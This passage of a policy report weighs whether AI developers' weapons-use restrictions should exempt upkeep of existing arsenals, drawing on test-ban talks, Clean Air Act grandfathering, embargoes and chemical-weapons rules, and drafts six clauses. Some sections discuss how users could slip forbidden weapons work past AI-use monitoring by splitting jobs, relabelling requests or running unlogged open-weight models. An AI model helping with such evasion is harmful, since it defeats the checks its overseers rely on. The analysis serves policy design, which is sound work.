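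Britain and France made a separate proposal for safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one every five or ten years. The non-nuclear states all opposed writing exceptions into the treaty. India and Pakistan replied that a country that doubted a weapon's safety should get rid of it. The United States, Russia and China also opposed the proposal, apparently because nobody could verify that such a test was not being used to improve a design. Britain and France withdrew the proposal in April 1995.

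In August 1995, France and then the United States accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, known as zero yield. Britain, Russia and China followed by May 1996. Public anger at new French tests in the Pacific was a major reason. The complete ban also ended an argument the five countries had failed to settle over how large an explosion to allow, and it meant that no one had to measure very small explosions or judge their purpose.

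### India's objection to laboratory work

The zero-yield rule stopped the explosions but let laboratory work continue. In June 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, complained that the draft treaty would let nuclear powers refine their arsenals "at their test sites and in their laboratories", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996). India Environment Portal (1996) quotes her demand that the treaty leave no loophole, "either explosive-based or non-explosive based". The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records that Indonesia had proposed a ban on simulated tests and that Iran's ambassador, at the same meeting as Ghose, objected to simulations and to subcritical tests, which are experiments on plutonium that never start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

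John Holum, the US arms-control director, replied that the ban would still prevent the nuclear powers from pursuing new or advanced weapon technologies. The Acronym Institute describes his speech as an attempt to recover the trust Washington had lost by announcing subcritical tests in Nevada. The United States also insisted that the treaty must not prohibit work needed to keep its stockpile safe and reliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Status of Negotiations*.

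Stockpile stewardship also had a political defence. President Clinton accepted a zero-yield test ban on conditions that included a well-funded stewardship programme, and he reserved the right to leave the treaty and test if officials could no longer vouch for a crucial type of warhead. On this view, the exemption for laboratory work made the stricter rule possible, because without stewardship Clinton might not have won enough support at home for a complete ban. A government might similarly accept a firm restriction on AI help with new weapons if it could still use AI to maintain its old ones.

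Both sides turned out to be partly right. The United States still had no newly designed warhead years later, as Holum's argument implied. But even without test explosions, the W76 became far better at destroying silos, which was the kind of refinement India had warned about. Other negotiators suspected that India was looking for grounds to reject the treaty, and it did test nuclear weapons in 1998. The tests may shed light on India's motives, but they don't make its objection wrong.

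### What a model can know about a request

Governments that suspect each other of cheating on a treaty have satellites, spies and sometimes inspectors. An AI model has little beyond the conversation.

An engineer at a missile depot might ask how a certain adhesive behaves at 200 degrees because a seal has come loose. A designer might ask the same question about a missile that doesn't exist yet. The model could give both the same correct answer. But it may have no record of what the user asked a colleague or another model the day before, and often it cannot verify that the user works at a depot. A human expert sitting beside the engineer would know most of this without asking.

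A model also handles far more requests than any expert. Suppose 200 depots each send 500 requests a month, and 50 of the requests from one depot serve a forbidden project. An automatic filter that flags 90 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones would produce 45 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer checking the flags one at a time would see about 22 false alarms for every real case, and would probably start approving flagged requests with little scrutiny.

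The same flags are much more informative when the reviewer sorts them by account. An ordinary depot would have about 5 flags and the suspicious one about 50. Even if the filter caught only 30 percent of the forbidden requests, the suspicious depot would still have about 20. These numbers are invented, and a depot with an unusual weapon might collect many flags for innocent reasons. But a reviewer could reasonably ask a depot with that many flags for documents before helping further.

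### Whether AI help is easier to audit

Supporters of an exemption can reply that gradual upgrades are easier to detect when the advice comes from an AI service. When the engineer telephones a retired designer, there is usually no record of what he told her, but an AI service can keep every question, file and answer. A reviewer can then compare the combined effect of a year's changes to one missile with the approved configuration. That would expose the five 4 percent changes, and it could show that a series of harmless-looking questions added up to a new guidance system.

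This reply is strong where someone independent can read the logs. It fails for open-weight models, because a laboratory that runs one on its own computers decides what to record. Sealed military networks, such as those that run Claude Gov, pose a similar problem. Armed forces also have good reason to keep the logs from outsiders. A year of questions about why a missile fails would be very useful to an enemy, and a developer that stored such logs for many countries would be an obvious target for spies. The customer could keep the logs on its own network and let a cleared inspector read them there, but the developer would then have to trust the inspector.

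Logs also miss some of the routes. They can show small changes adding up and, if most of the work passes through the same service, a job split into pieces. They are less help with relabelling, because a false description in the request is simply repeated in the log, so the reviewer still needs the design documents. They cannot show what engineers later do with knowledge gained from permitted work.

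AI may also weaken an older safeguard, which is that people working on a secret project can object, resign or tell a newspaper. Improving a missile once took dozens of engineers, any of whom might have done so. If AI lets five people do the work of thirty, there are 25 fewer people who might speak up. A developer that offers its logs as a replacement for those people should make sure someone reads the logs.

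## How an exemption favours existing arsenals

Opponents object to the exemption even if every depot uses AI only for upkeep, because a rule that forbids AI help with new weapons but allows it for old ones favours states that are already armed. If one country owns 300 missiles and its neighbour owns none, the first could use AI to maintain its missiles, but the neighbour could not use AI to build its first.

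The exemption could also keep those missiles in service longer. If they cost $60 million a year to maintain and the government thinks they are worth $55 million a year, it will retire them. If AI cuts the cost to $50 million, the government will keep them. The country then has 300 missiles that it would otherwise have scrapped, even though none of them has become more capable.

Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering, which means applying a new rule to new things while leaving existing ones under the old rule. The best-measured example comes from American air pollution law.

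### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

In 1970 the US Congress set emission standards for new power plants. In 1977 it added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Congress exempted existing plants, partly because fitting scrubbers to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years of service. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

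Owners lost the exemption if they modified a plant. The law defines a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions, which, read literally, could include replacing a leaky pipe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore excluded "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", and then had to decide what was routine.

The main test came from the Wisconsin Electric Power Company, which decided in 1987 to overhaul its 50-year-old Port Washington plant instead of replacing it as planned (Parker, 1992). The steam drums in four of the five units had cracked, and the company had shut one unit down completely because its drum might burst. The company argued that it was only replacing worn equipment with similar equipment, so the plant would run as it had before.

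The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990). The judges thought the company's reading would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" from the standards. They also upheld the EPA's finding that the work was not routine. The EPA had based that finding on several factors that a reviewer could also apply to weapons.

| Factor | The Port Washington overhaul | Question for a weapon |
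|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent | New 60-foot steam drums and new air heaters, with each unit out of service for nine months | Are mechanics replacing a part or rebuilding the weapon? |
| Purpose | To run until 2010 instead of retiring in 1992 or 1999 | Will it serve past its planned retirement? |
| Frequency | Once or twice in a unit's life | Do depots do this job regularly? |
| Cost | At least $70.5 million | How does the cost compare with a new weapon's? |

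The company objected that every repair extends a plant's life. The judges replied that the company's planned retirement dates must already have assumed some repairs, whereas the overhaul would keep the plant running long after those dates. The same distinction would work for missiles, since replacing a flat battery helps a missile reach its planned retirement, but a life extension postpones it. An opponent who worries about entrenchment could accept AI help with the battery and still object to the life extension.

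The case also shows how much depends on the baseline. The EPA compared the plant's emissions after the overhaul with its recent emissions, when it was worn out, rather than with what its designers had intended, so restoring lost capacity counted as an increase. A weapons rule that used the approved configuration as its baseline would have treated the same overhaul as upkeep, because it only restored the plant's original capacity. The court did, however, reject the agency's use of the plant's potential emissions to calculate the increase in yearly pollution, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990).

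In 1999 the government sued seven electricity companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work they had done up to 20 years earlier. The companies said the EPA had radically changed its definition of routine maintenance, which the EPA denied.

In 2003 the EPA tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a fixed cost threshold. Its new rule let an owner replace a part with an identical or equivalent one if the part cost no more than 20 percent of the price of replacing the whole unit. The replacement also had to leave the unit's basic design unchanged and keep it within its legal emission limits. The threshold was generous, given that Wisconsin Electric had argued its new air heaters would cost less than 6 percent of the price of a new facility.

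The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule in December 2003, before it took effect, and struck it down in *State of New York, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The court held that "any physical change" covered a change however little it cost, and that the EPA could not excuse replacements that significantly increased emissions. The decision rested on Congress's wording, so it does not prevent an AI rule from including a cost threshold. But cost is a poor measure of what a change does to a weapon, because even a small part like the W76's fuze can add a lot of capability.

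### Whether the exemption kept old plants running

The exemption seems to have prolonged the old plants' lives. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the new standards. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and increased its running time by about 1,150 hours a year.

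Those figures imply that about 1.6 percent of exempt boilers retired each year, whereas 4 percent would have without the exemption. If those rates held for 20 years, about 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44 without the exemption.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In their 2022 working paper, Bialek and colleagues put the difference at 1.5 percentage points and the damage from extra sulphur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year. By 2025 the damage estimate was up to $2.5 billion a year. Synapse's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998) estimated that the exemption saved existing coal plants roughly $9 billion a year in pollution controls, but concluded that equal standards would not have closed many of them.

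In *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a preliminary paper, Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) found only "suggestive" evidence of longer lives. They also looked at whether owners neglected useful work for fear of losing the exemption. They found that owners at risk of enforcement cut their capital spending, but found no discernible loss of fuel efficiency.

One of their examples shows why owners complained. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made its units more efficient and reliable. An EPA official ruled this a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level. A similar cap on range might suit a missile whose only available replacement battery outperforms the original.

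### Where the parallel with weapons fails

An AI weapons restriction exists to discourage new missiles, which are usually more capable than old ones. If the owner of an old missile would otherwise replace it, someone who wants fewer new weapons should be glad that it lasts. Coal plants were different because a new plant was cleaner than the old one it replaced, so delaying its construction increased pollution.

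The exemption also saves a weapon's owner less than an exemption from pollution rules saves the owner of an old power plant. Bialek and colleagues cite an EPA estimate that a scrubber for a fairly small 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, which is a large added cost for a new plant. A state that builds a new missile without one developer's AI model loses some engineering time, and it may be able to use another model. Governments also keep weapons mainly because they fear other states, so they are less likely than an electricity company to retire old equipment because of its running costs.

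The political part of the parallel is stronger. Once electricity companies had an exemption, they had a reason to defend it and to argue for a broad definition of "routine". Maintenance contractors and armed forces would have the same reason to defend an AI exemption once their budgets depended on it. A developer that expected to narrow the exemption later might face objections from its largest customers.

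### The complaint of non-nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a grandfathering rule. It recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967, which limits the group to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

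Many non-nuclear states complain that they have kept their promise while the five have spent half a century renewing their arsenals. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases at the same court. In its case against Britain, it objected both to improving the arsenal and to maintaining it indefinitely. The court dismissed that case in 2016 because it found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began, so it never decided whether upkeep can break Article VI.

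The nuclear powers can reply that Article VI sets no deadline and does not mention maintenance. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the fall came in the decade or so after the Cold War, and China's arsenal is now growing. Under the treaty's wording, upkeep is easy to defend during honest negotiations but harder to defend when none are taking place, as in most of 2026. An AI developer has no duties under Article VI, but if it exempted nuclear upkeep, it would give the five recognised nuclear powers another privilege in a system that already favours them.

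States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The treaty does not exempt existing arsenals. It bans possessing and stockpiling nuclear weapons, and it bans assisting anyone "in any way" to do so. It does not mention maintenance, but someone who keeps a warhead working is very plausibly assisting its owner to possess it. Members must also prevent people under their jurisdiction from breaking the ban, so a developer in Ireland or Austria could be in legal trouble for work that is lawful in California.

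Even this treaty leaves room for some upkeep. A nuclear-armed state that joins must immediately take its weapons out of operation and destroy them by a deadline, which the members decided in 2022 should be no more than ten years away. Until the warheads are destroyed, someone has to keep them safe, though not ready to fire.

### What investors count as involvement

Investors who avoid nuclear weapons have had to decide whether to also avoid companies that only maintain them. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a project of the campaign groups PAX and ICAN, lists companies that work on nuclear weapons and the banks and funds that finance those companies. It includes contractors that support missiles already in service, such as the Minuteman III, even if another company built them.

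Norway's oil fund has narrower guidelines, which bar investment in companies that develop or produce nuclear weapons or their key components but do not mention maintenance. Yet in 2006 the finance ministry, advised by the fund's Council on Ethics, excluded companies including Boeing and Northrop Grumman, whose nuclear work at the time included maintaining and upgrading decades-old intercontinental missiles. The distinction between upkeep and production evidently did not prevent their exclusion.

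The fund may treat upkeep differently in future. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers feared the existing guidelines might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies, which have become important suppliers to armed forces.

Investors can apply a broad restriction with little harm, because selling shares in a company that repairs missiles doesn't make anyone at the depot less safe. A developer that withdraws a tool from the people who check those missiles for leaks may put people there at greater risk.

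### South Africa without spare parts

If upkeep entrenches arsenals, withholding it might shrink them. Governments have tried this with spare parts, and the results were mixed.

In November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on apartheid South Africa. Resolution 418 covered weapons, ammunition, spare parts, and equipment and licences for maintaining weapons. It had no exemption for maintaining weapons South Africa already owned.

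The embargo did wear down parts of the air force. The clearest case is the Shackleton, a British-built aircraft that patrolled the sea routes around the Cape. South African engineers kept the fleet flying for seven years after the embargo began, but parts ran short and the airframes aged. The air force retired its last Shackletons in 1984 without a comparable replacement. By the late 1980s, its fighters over Angola also faced newer Soviet-built aircraft, and South Africa couldn't buy anything comparable abroad.

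But the South African government responded to the embargo by expanding its own arms industry under Armscor, the state weapons company. Besides making spare parts, the industry rebuilt old British Centurion tanks as the improved Olifant and, with Israeli help, turned ageing French Mirage fighters into the Cheetah. Its G5 howitzer, developed with foreign expertise, was among the longest-ranged guns of its day. In 1984 the Security Council asked states not to buy South African weapons, which suggests that the embargo had not simply worn down the country's forces.

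South Africa also built six nuclear weapons during these years. It had started the programme before the mandatory embargo, and its leaders had other reasons for wanting a bomb, so the embargo was at most part of the cause. Still, a state that cannot trust foreigners to maintain its forces has more reason to build weapons it can maintain alone.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran is a clearer test of what happens to one type of weapon when foreign support ends. Before the 1979 revolution, it had received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States, among the most complicated aircraft of their time. The American technicians left, and Washington cut off parts after Iranian students took US diplomats hostage that November. Iraq invaded less than a year later.

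The number of F-14s ready to fly fell quickly, though nobody outside Iran knows by how much. Estimates for the war years range from fewer than ten to several dozen. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, and Iran secretly bought parts abroad. The fleet shrank, but it fought through all eight years of the war, and Iran was still flying some of the aircraft in 2022.

Iranian engineers learned to overhaul the F-14 themselves. When its long-range American missiles ran short, they adapted a ground-launched missile for it, and much later Iran announced production of its own missile based on the American one. The United States kept trying to keep spare parts from Iran. After the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had many of them shredded, and Congress banned sales of the parts.

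The embargo put crews at risk, because their engines might contain worn or copied parts, but it did not endanger the people who imposed it. An F-14 crashed soon after take-off in January 2012, killing both men aboard. Another crashed in June 2022 after an engine failure, but its crew ejected. Old aircraft also crash in well-supplied air forces, so neither accident proves that the embargo was to blame.

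Both embargoes were far stronger than a refusal by one AI developer would be. The first bound every UN member, and in the second, the United States was the only maker of the aircraft and controlled the main supply of its parts. Even so, neither embargo disarmed its target within a decade. The developer would also be withholding knowledge rather than parts, and knowledge is easier to replace. A state that gets a capable model elsewhere could use it to copy embargoed parts, work that took Iran's engineers years.

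### Replies to the objection

Supporters of an exemption point out that arms treaties routinely freeze existing forces without abolishing them. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers on each side but let both modernise the missiles. The Washington naval treaty let navies rebuild old battleships. Negotiators accepted these terms because states rarely sign treaties that would make their forces deteriorate.

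This argument is a good defence of treaties but a weaker defence of a company's policy. The governments that signed those treaties negotiated them, and each got something in return. When a developer exempts existing arsenals, a neighbouring state without missiles hasn't agreed to the exemption. An exemption in an international agreement would answer this complaint much better, especially if the armed states also accepted cuts.

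Supporters also argue that upkeep reduces demand for new weapons. Suppose a government always wants 300 missiles. If each lasts 30 years, it must buy ten a year on average. If better upkeep makes them last 45 years, it needs fewer than seven a year, and its factories have less work to keep them going between orders. JASON's early finding that plutonium pits last a long time similarly eased the pressure to make new ones.

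If the government would instead have retired the missiles without replacing them, better upkeep gives the country 300 missiles for 15 years in which it would have had none. So whether upkeep entrenches an arsenal depends on what the owner would do when its weapons wore out. The main nuclear powers usually replace theirs. The United States is developing a successor to the Minuteman III, and Britain is building new submarines for its Trident missiles. A state is more likely to give up old weapons it barely wants, such as ageing cluster munitions or an obsolete missile in store, and the objection is strong in those cases.

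Refusing to help with upkeep may even lead owners to buy replacements sooner, much as Owens predicted that a test ban would lead to more powerful warheads. South Africa's Cheetah shows that a government can also respond by improving what it has. Someone who wants to use refusal for disarmament should therefore pick owners who are already hesitating and would find a replacement expensive or politically difficult, which a developer that refuses everyone does not do.

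### Refusing to take part

Pacifists can accept all of these replies and still refuse to help maintain arsenals, because their aim is to take no part in preparing to kill people. This position doesn't depend on whether refusing would shrink anyone's arsenal.

This argument doesn't depend on the evidence about Iran's fighters or American power plants, which makes it hard to refute but also limits what it can justify. It gives a developer or an engineer a reason to refuse to help, but it gives a legislator much less reason to forbid everyone else from helping, because legislators need to explain what a law will achieve.

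This argument also commits anyone who makes it to more than a ban on new weapons. A developer that refuses to design missiles but helps an army keep old ones ready has still taken part in preparing for war, as Lucy Suchman's criticism of OpenAI implied. If it sells the same army a model for planning fuel deliveries, it has probably taken part too. Conscientious objectors in Britain faced this problem in the First World War. Some accepted non-combatant work in the army, while others, known as absolutists, refused any service that would free another man to fight.

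Pacifists can still help with disposal and accident prevention, since neither helps anyone kill. Checking a warhead's explosive for cracks is a harder case, because it protects the people who guard the warhead but also lets its owner confirm that it will work. An absolutist would refuse to do that check and accept some of the responsibility if the warhead then hurt someone.

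## Writing the exemption and applying it to cases

A developer or legislator who rejects the absolutist's position still has to write a rule. The six draft clauses below, and the verdicts on the cases that follow, are this report's own. No company or government has adopted the clauses, though most resemble an existing one.

### Six draft clauses

| Option | Draft clause | Sign that it is failing |
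|---|---|---|
| No exemption | "Users may not use the model for any work on a weapon, from its design to its disposal." | Depots report hazards that a refused check might have found, or their staff switch to models nobody monitors |
| Silence | "Users may not use the model to develop, produce or modify weapons." | Similar requests get different answers |
| Blanket | "This ban does not apply to the maintenance, support or disposal of weapons already in service." | Old weapons gain range, accuracy or new kinds of target |
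| Restoration | "Users may use the model to keep a weapon in its approved configuration or return it to that state, including with substitute parts that perform no better." | Dangerous original parts stay in place, or owners keep revising the approved configuration |
| Hazard reduction | "Users may use the model to make a weapon less likely to cause an accident, including by changing its design, if the change adds no capability." | Users describe every fault as a hazard |
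| Conditional | "Until the agreement expires, the users it names may use the model for upkeep, safety changes and disposal on the weapons it lists, if the work adds no capability and an outside reviewer can inspect the records." | Reviewers renew every agreement without opening the records |

The blanket, restoration, hazard-reduction and conditional clauses are exceptions to the total ban in the top row. Silence here means a narrower ban that doesn't mention upkeep.

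A total ban is easy to understand and hard to exploit, and it suits a developer that wants no part in weapons. OpenAI's public policy comes closest to one. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons Development Including CBRNE* describes the policy's weapons clause as "stated without exception", although the clause doesn't clearly cover repair, and OpenAI can approve national security work separately. The draft here is stricter because it would also stop the model from helping to take a weapon apart.

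A developer whose policy doesn't mention upkeep can see real requests before committing to a rule. Anthropic is in roughly this position, with a policy that forbids modifying weapons but doesn't mention repairing them. The weakness is that the answer may depend on whether an engineer calls the same job "repair" or "modification".

A blanket exemption is easy to administer, and depots can plan around it without showing anyone secret documents. The EU included a similar exemption in its arms embargo on Russia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014) banned arms sales to Russia and arms purchases from it, except for contracts signed before 1 August 2014 and parts and services for "the maintenance and safety of existing capabilities within the Union". The second exception helped EU members that still used Russian-made equipment.

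The exception for old contracts went badly. Guarascio (2022) reports that it allowed sales to Russia, with France and Germany among the largest exporters, and that EU governments agreed to scrap it only in April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Eliassen and Maggiore (2022) report in *EU closed loophole for arms sales to Russia only after public disclosure* that the governments acted only after journalists had exposed the sales. The exception for upkeep seems to have caused less trouble, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, still lists it in its account of the embargo.

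The EU's upkeep exception specified whose weapons it covered, and the same decision banned technical help with maintaining weapons in Russia. The contracts exception depended only on when the parties had signed, so it could cover new weapons as well as spare parts. A blanket AI exemption for weapons "already in service" would avoid the mistake of covering new weapons, but unlike the upkeep exception, it would help every owner maintain its weapons.

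The restoration clause has a closer precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons but lets them carry out "standard maintenance" on the stocks until then. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, can monitor all of this maintenance. Under the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the convention's verification annex, maintenance may not replace the chemical agent or the munition bodies, or modify the munitions' original characteristics. This rule is attractive to an AI developer because it refers to documents that already exist. But it also rules out safety changes, which matters more for a missile with decades left in service than for a shell due for destruction.

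The convention treats the factories that made chemical weapons more strictly. Before destroying a factory, a member may maintain it "only for safety reasons", according to the text in acts.co.za's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and its Verification*. Yet the permitted work includes visual inspection, preventive maintenance and routine repairs. That is most of what any maintenance crew does, so ordinary upkeep can easily count as safety work. Unlike the factory rule, the draft hazard-reduction clause allows a change to the design.

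A conditional exemption lets a developer help one air force and not another, and stop when circumstances change. It also takes the most work, and a small country's depot may wait months for an agreement that a large customer gets in weeks. The convention's rules for chemical stocks share some features with a conditional exemption, including outside monitors and a deadline. Anthropic's tailored government contracts share others, since Anthropic considers a customer's safeguards and independent oversight before agreeing to one.

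### The drafter's steps

The drafter should first choose which weapons the exemption covers. Most conventional weapons can share a clause. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions need a separate one wherever the owner has joined a treaty banning them. Nuclear weapons also need their own clause, because research on ageing warheads can help in designing new ones. The nuclear ban treaty may also forbid a developer in a member state to help maintain them at all. A general phrase such as "existing weapons" would cover all of these, whether or not the drafter had considered each kind.

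Existing treaties largely settle this question for chemical and biological weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. The remaining weapons are mainly old shells that people dig up, munitions that one country abandoned in another, and anything a government has hidden. AI could help store these safely, maintain them within the convention's limits and plan their destruction. It should not suggest dumping them in water, burying them or burning them in open pits, all of which the OPCW lists as forbidden. The Biological Weapons Convention required its original members to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use within nine months, so there is no lawful arsenal for AI to help maintain, only material to contain until it is destroyed.

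The next step is to fix the baseline and its date. The date of the proposal's publication is safer than the date the restriction takes effect. If a parliament debates a bill for a year, the later date gives owners a year to approve upgrades and make them part of the baseline. SALT II's negotiators took a similar precaution by choosing a baseline date about seven weeks before the signing.

A baseline date is of little use without a record of what existed then. The OPCW requires members to declare the type, size and number of their chemical munitions at each site, and sends inspectors to check. An AI developer can't inspect missiles, and few armed forces would give it their design files. But the owner could keep the files and give the developer a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If a dispute arose years later, a reviewer with security clearance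 could use the fingerprint to check that the files presented are the ones that existed on the baseline date, though not that they were accurate then.

The drafter must then say who certifies that a job is upkeep. The depot engineer knows the weapon best, but she also wants the work done. A better choice is someone who works in the office that controls the weapon's design documents and does not report to the manager who requested the job. The developer or an outside reviewer can check a sample of the certifications.

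The certifier's signature also affects who is to blame if the work turns out to be an upgrade. The EU's embargo protects people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it, and it forbids knowingly taking part in schemes to evade it. An AI rule could borrow both provisions. A manager who split an upgrade into innocent-looking repairs would then lose his account, but an engineer who honestly relied on a certificate would keep hers.

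The certifier should not have the power to waive the rule. The US Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer that kind of power over its own AI policy. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer may waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", after consulting other officials and recording the reasons. The waiver can't override the law, but the department's own prohibitions now depend on that officer's judgement. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons is stricter. It allows waivers only for urgent military need, and one of four senior officials has to request one from the deputy secretary. An upkeep exemption might need a similar waiver for wartime emergencies. The waiver should last days rather than months, and the outside reviewer should be told about every one.

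When the model can't tell upkeep from improvement, it could begin by asking what the work would let the weapon do that it can't do now. It can give any help that doesn't depend on the answer and refer the rest to a reviewer. If people are in immediate danger, it should first help them make the weapon safe and decide later whether the work counts as upkeep. Anthropic has a comparable rule that dangerous machinery under a model's control must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the company's services. A maintenance agent that refuses halfway through a job should also have to leave the weapon safe and tell the crew that it has stopped.

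Some users aren't allowed to give the model documents, however. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that bars staff from entering non-public code, schematics or documentation into a generative AI tool unless the tool runs on the department's own systems and the department has approved it. An American engineer who pasted her missile's approved configuration into an ordinary chatbot would satisfy the restoration test but break the Pentagon's rule. To work for secret weapons, the exemption therefore needs a model on the customer's network and a certifier who works there.

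The last step is to set the records, the audit and the expiry date. The same instruction requires software teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. An exemption could add to those records the weapon's name, what it could do before and after the work, and who certified the work. But the instruction requires suppliers to guarantee that they won't share the government's data, and it leaves monitoring to authorities the department designates. A drafter who wants an outside reviewer, such as an inspector general or a cleared auditor, has to name one in the agreement.

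An expiry date on the whole restriction gives less protection than it seems to. The EU's embargo originally ran for one year, but governments have renewed it ever since, and they could do so without reopening the argument about its exception for old contracts, which lasted nearly eight years. A drafter should therefore give the exemption its own, shorter term, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for it again.

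Deadlines can also slip. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members ten years to destroy their stocks, extendable to fifteen at most. That gave its first members until 2012 at the latest, but the United States didn't finish until 2023. The OPCW's requirement that members with an extension report every 90 days is still worth copying, because it ties extra time to extra scrutiny.

Finally, a drafter who borrows wording from another rule should name the edition. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year after that. If a clause relied on the directive's test for modified weapons without naming an edition, its meaning would change whenever the Pentagon rewrote the test.

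### Ten requests

Each request below describes its task honestly. "Depends" means the clause gives no answer without more facts or someone's judgement. Answers under the conditional clause assume that the agreement names the user and the weapon, and that someone has certified the work. Where the restriction is silent on upkeep, "yes" is only the most natural reading.

| Request | No exemption | Silence | Blanket | Restoration | Hazard reduction | Conditional |
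|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find corrosion in inspection photographs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite a torn maintenance manual | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Find or design an equal substitute for an obsolete chip | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same chip, with better guidance performance | No | No | Depends | No | No | No |
| Write a security patch | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
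| Forecast spare parts in peacetime | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| The same forecast during an offensive war | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | No |
| Model how a warhead ages | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Change a weapon so that it is less likely to detonate by accident | No | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan the dismantling of a retired weapon | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

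Most of the disagreement over ordinary tasks is easy to explain. The hazard-reduction clause, for example, would cover only the parts of the manual that protect people, and it would cover a security patch only if the flaw could cause an accident. The certifier can compare the two chips' specifications and what the missile does with each.

The restoration clause leaves out dismantling because taking a weapon apart doesn't return it to its approved configuration. This is a drafting error, included here because it is easy to make. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids it by listing preparation for destruction separately from maintenance. Adding "or dispose of it safely" to the draft would fix it.

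The options divide most evenly over the change that prevents accidental detonation, followed by the chip, the patch, the wartime forecast and the warhead model. The chip and the patch mostly need better documents, but the forecast and the warhead model, like the safety change, raise questions that documents can't settle.

### Preventing an accidental detonation

Suppose engineers want to replace a missile part that is in good order but has always carried a risk of setting off the warhead in a fire. The restoration clause doesn't allow the work because nothing has worn out, but the hazard-reduction clause does because the danger is real, even though it comes from the original design. If the restriction has no clause on upkeep, the word "modify" suggests that the AI should refuse, though a developer could reasonably decide that it covers only changes that make a weapon more effective. Under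 a blanket exemption for "maintenance", the weapon's owner decides whether redesign counts.

The answer should depend on how long the weapon will stay in service. Suppose the old part gives each missile store a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a new part would halve it. If the owner will destroy the missiles in two years, the change prevents about 1 accident per 10,000 stores. If the missiles will serve for 30 more years, it prevents about 15. Opening the missiles to fit the new part also carries some risk, which might cancel the benefit in the first case but probably not in the second. So the convention can sensibly forbid changes to chemical munitions that await destruction, but the same prohibition would not suit a missile in the middle of its service life.

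The exemption should allow the change if the certifier confirms that it adds no capability, and the reviewer should consider all the proposed changes together. If the replacement part is lighter and the engineers want to use the saved weight for more fuel, the model should help with the part but decline to help add the fuel.

### The same forecast in an offensive war

An air force might ask a model how many fuel pumps it will need over the next six months. In peacetime, most of the options let the model answer. If the air force is bombing a neighbour it has invaded, the calculation is the same except that it includes more flying hours. The blanket and restoration clauses still permit an answer, because they depend only on what happens to the weapon. Under the conditional clause, the developer can suspend the air force's access.

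The hazard-reduction clause is hard to apply to a forecast for ejection seats. The forecast protects pilots, as safety work does, but it also keeps fighters flying bombing missions, because an air force usually grounds a fighter whose seat has expired. Since the clause covers work based only on its effect on accidents, it can't be used to separate the safety benefit from the military one.

Somebody also has to decide whether the war is offensive. The model can't tell from an order for pumps, and the arsenal's owner will call the war defensive. The agreement should tie suspension to an event that outsiders can observe, such as a decision by the developer's government to suspend arms exports to that country, and let the developer suspend its help earlier if it publishes its reasons. Either trigger will sometimes be wrong, because governments can be slow to suspend sales to a friendly country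 and a developer may be badly informed about a distant war.

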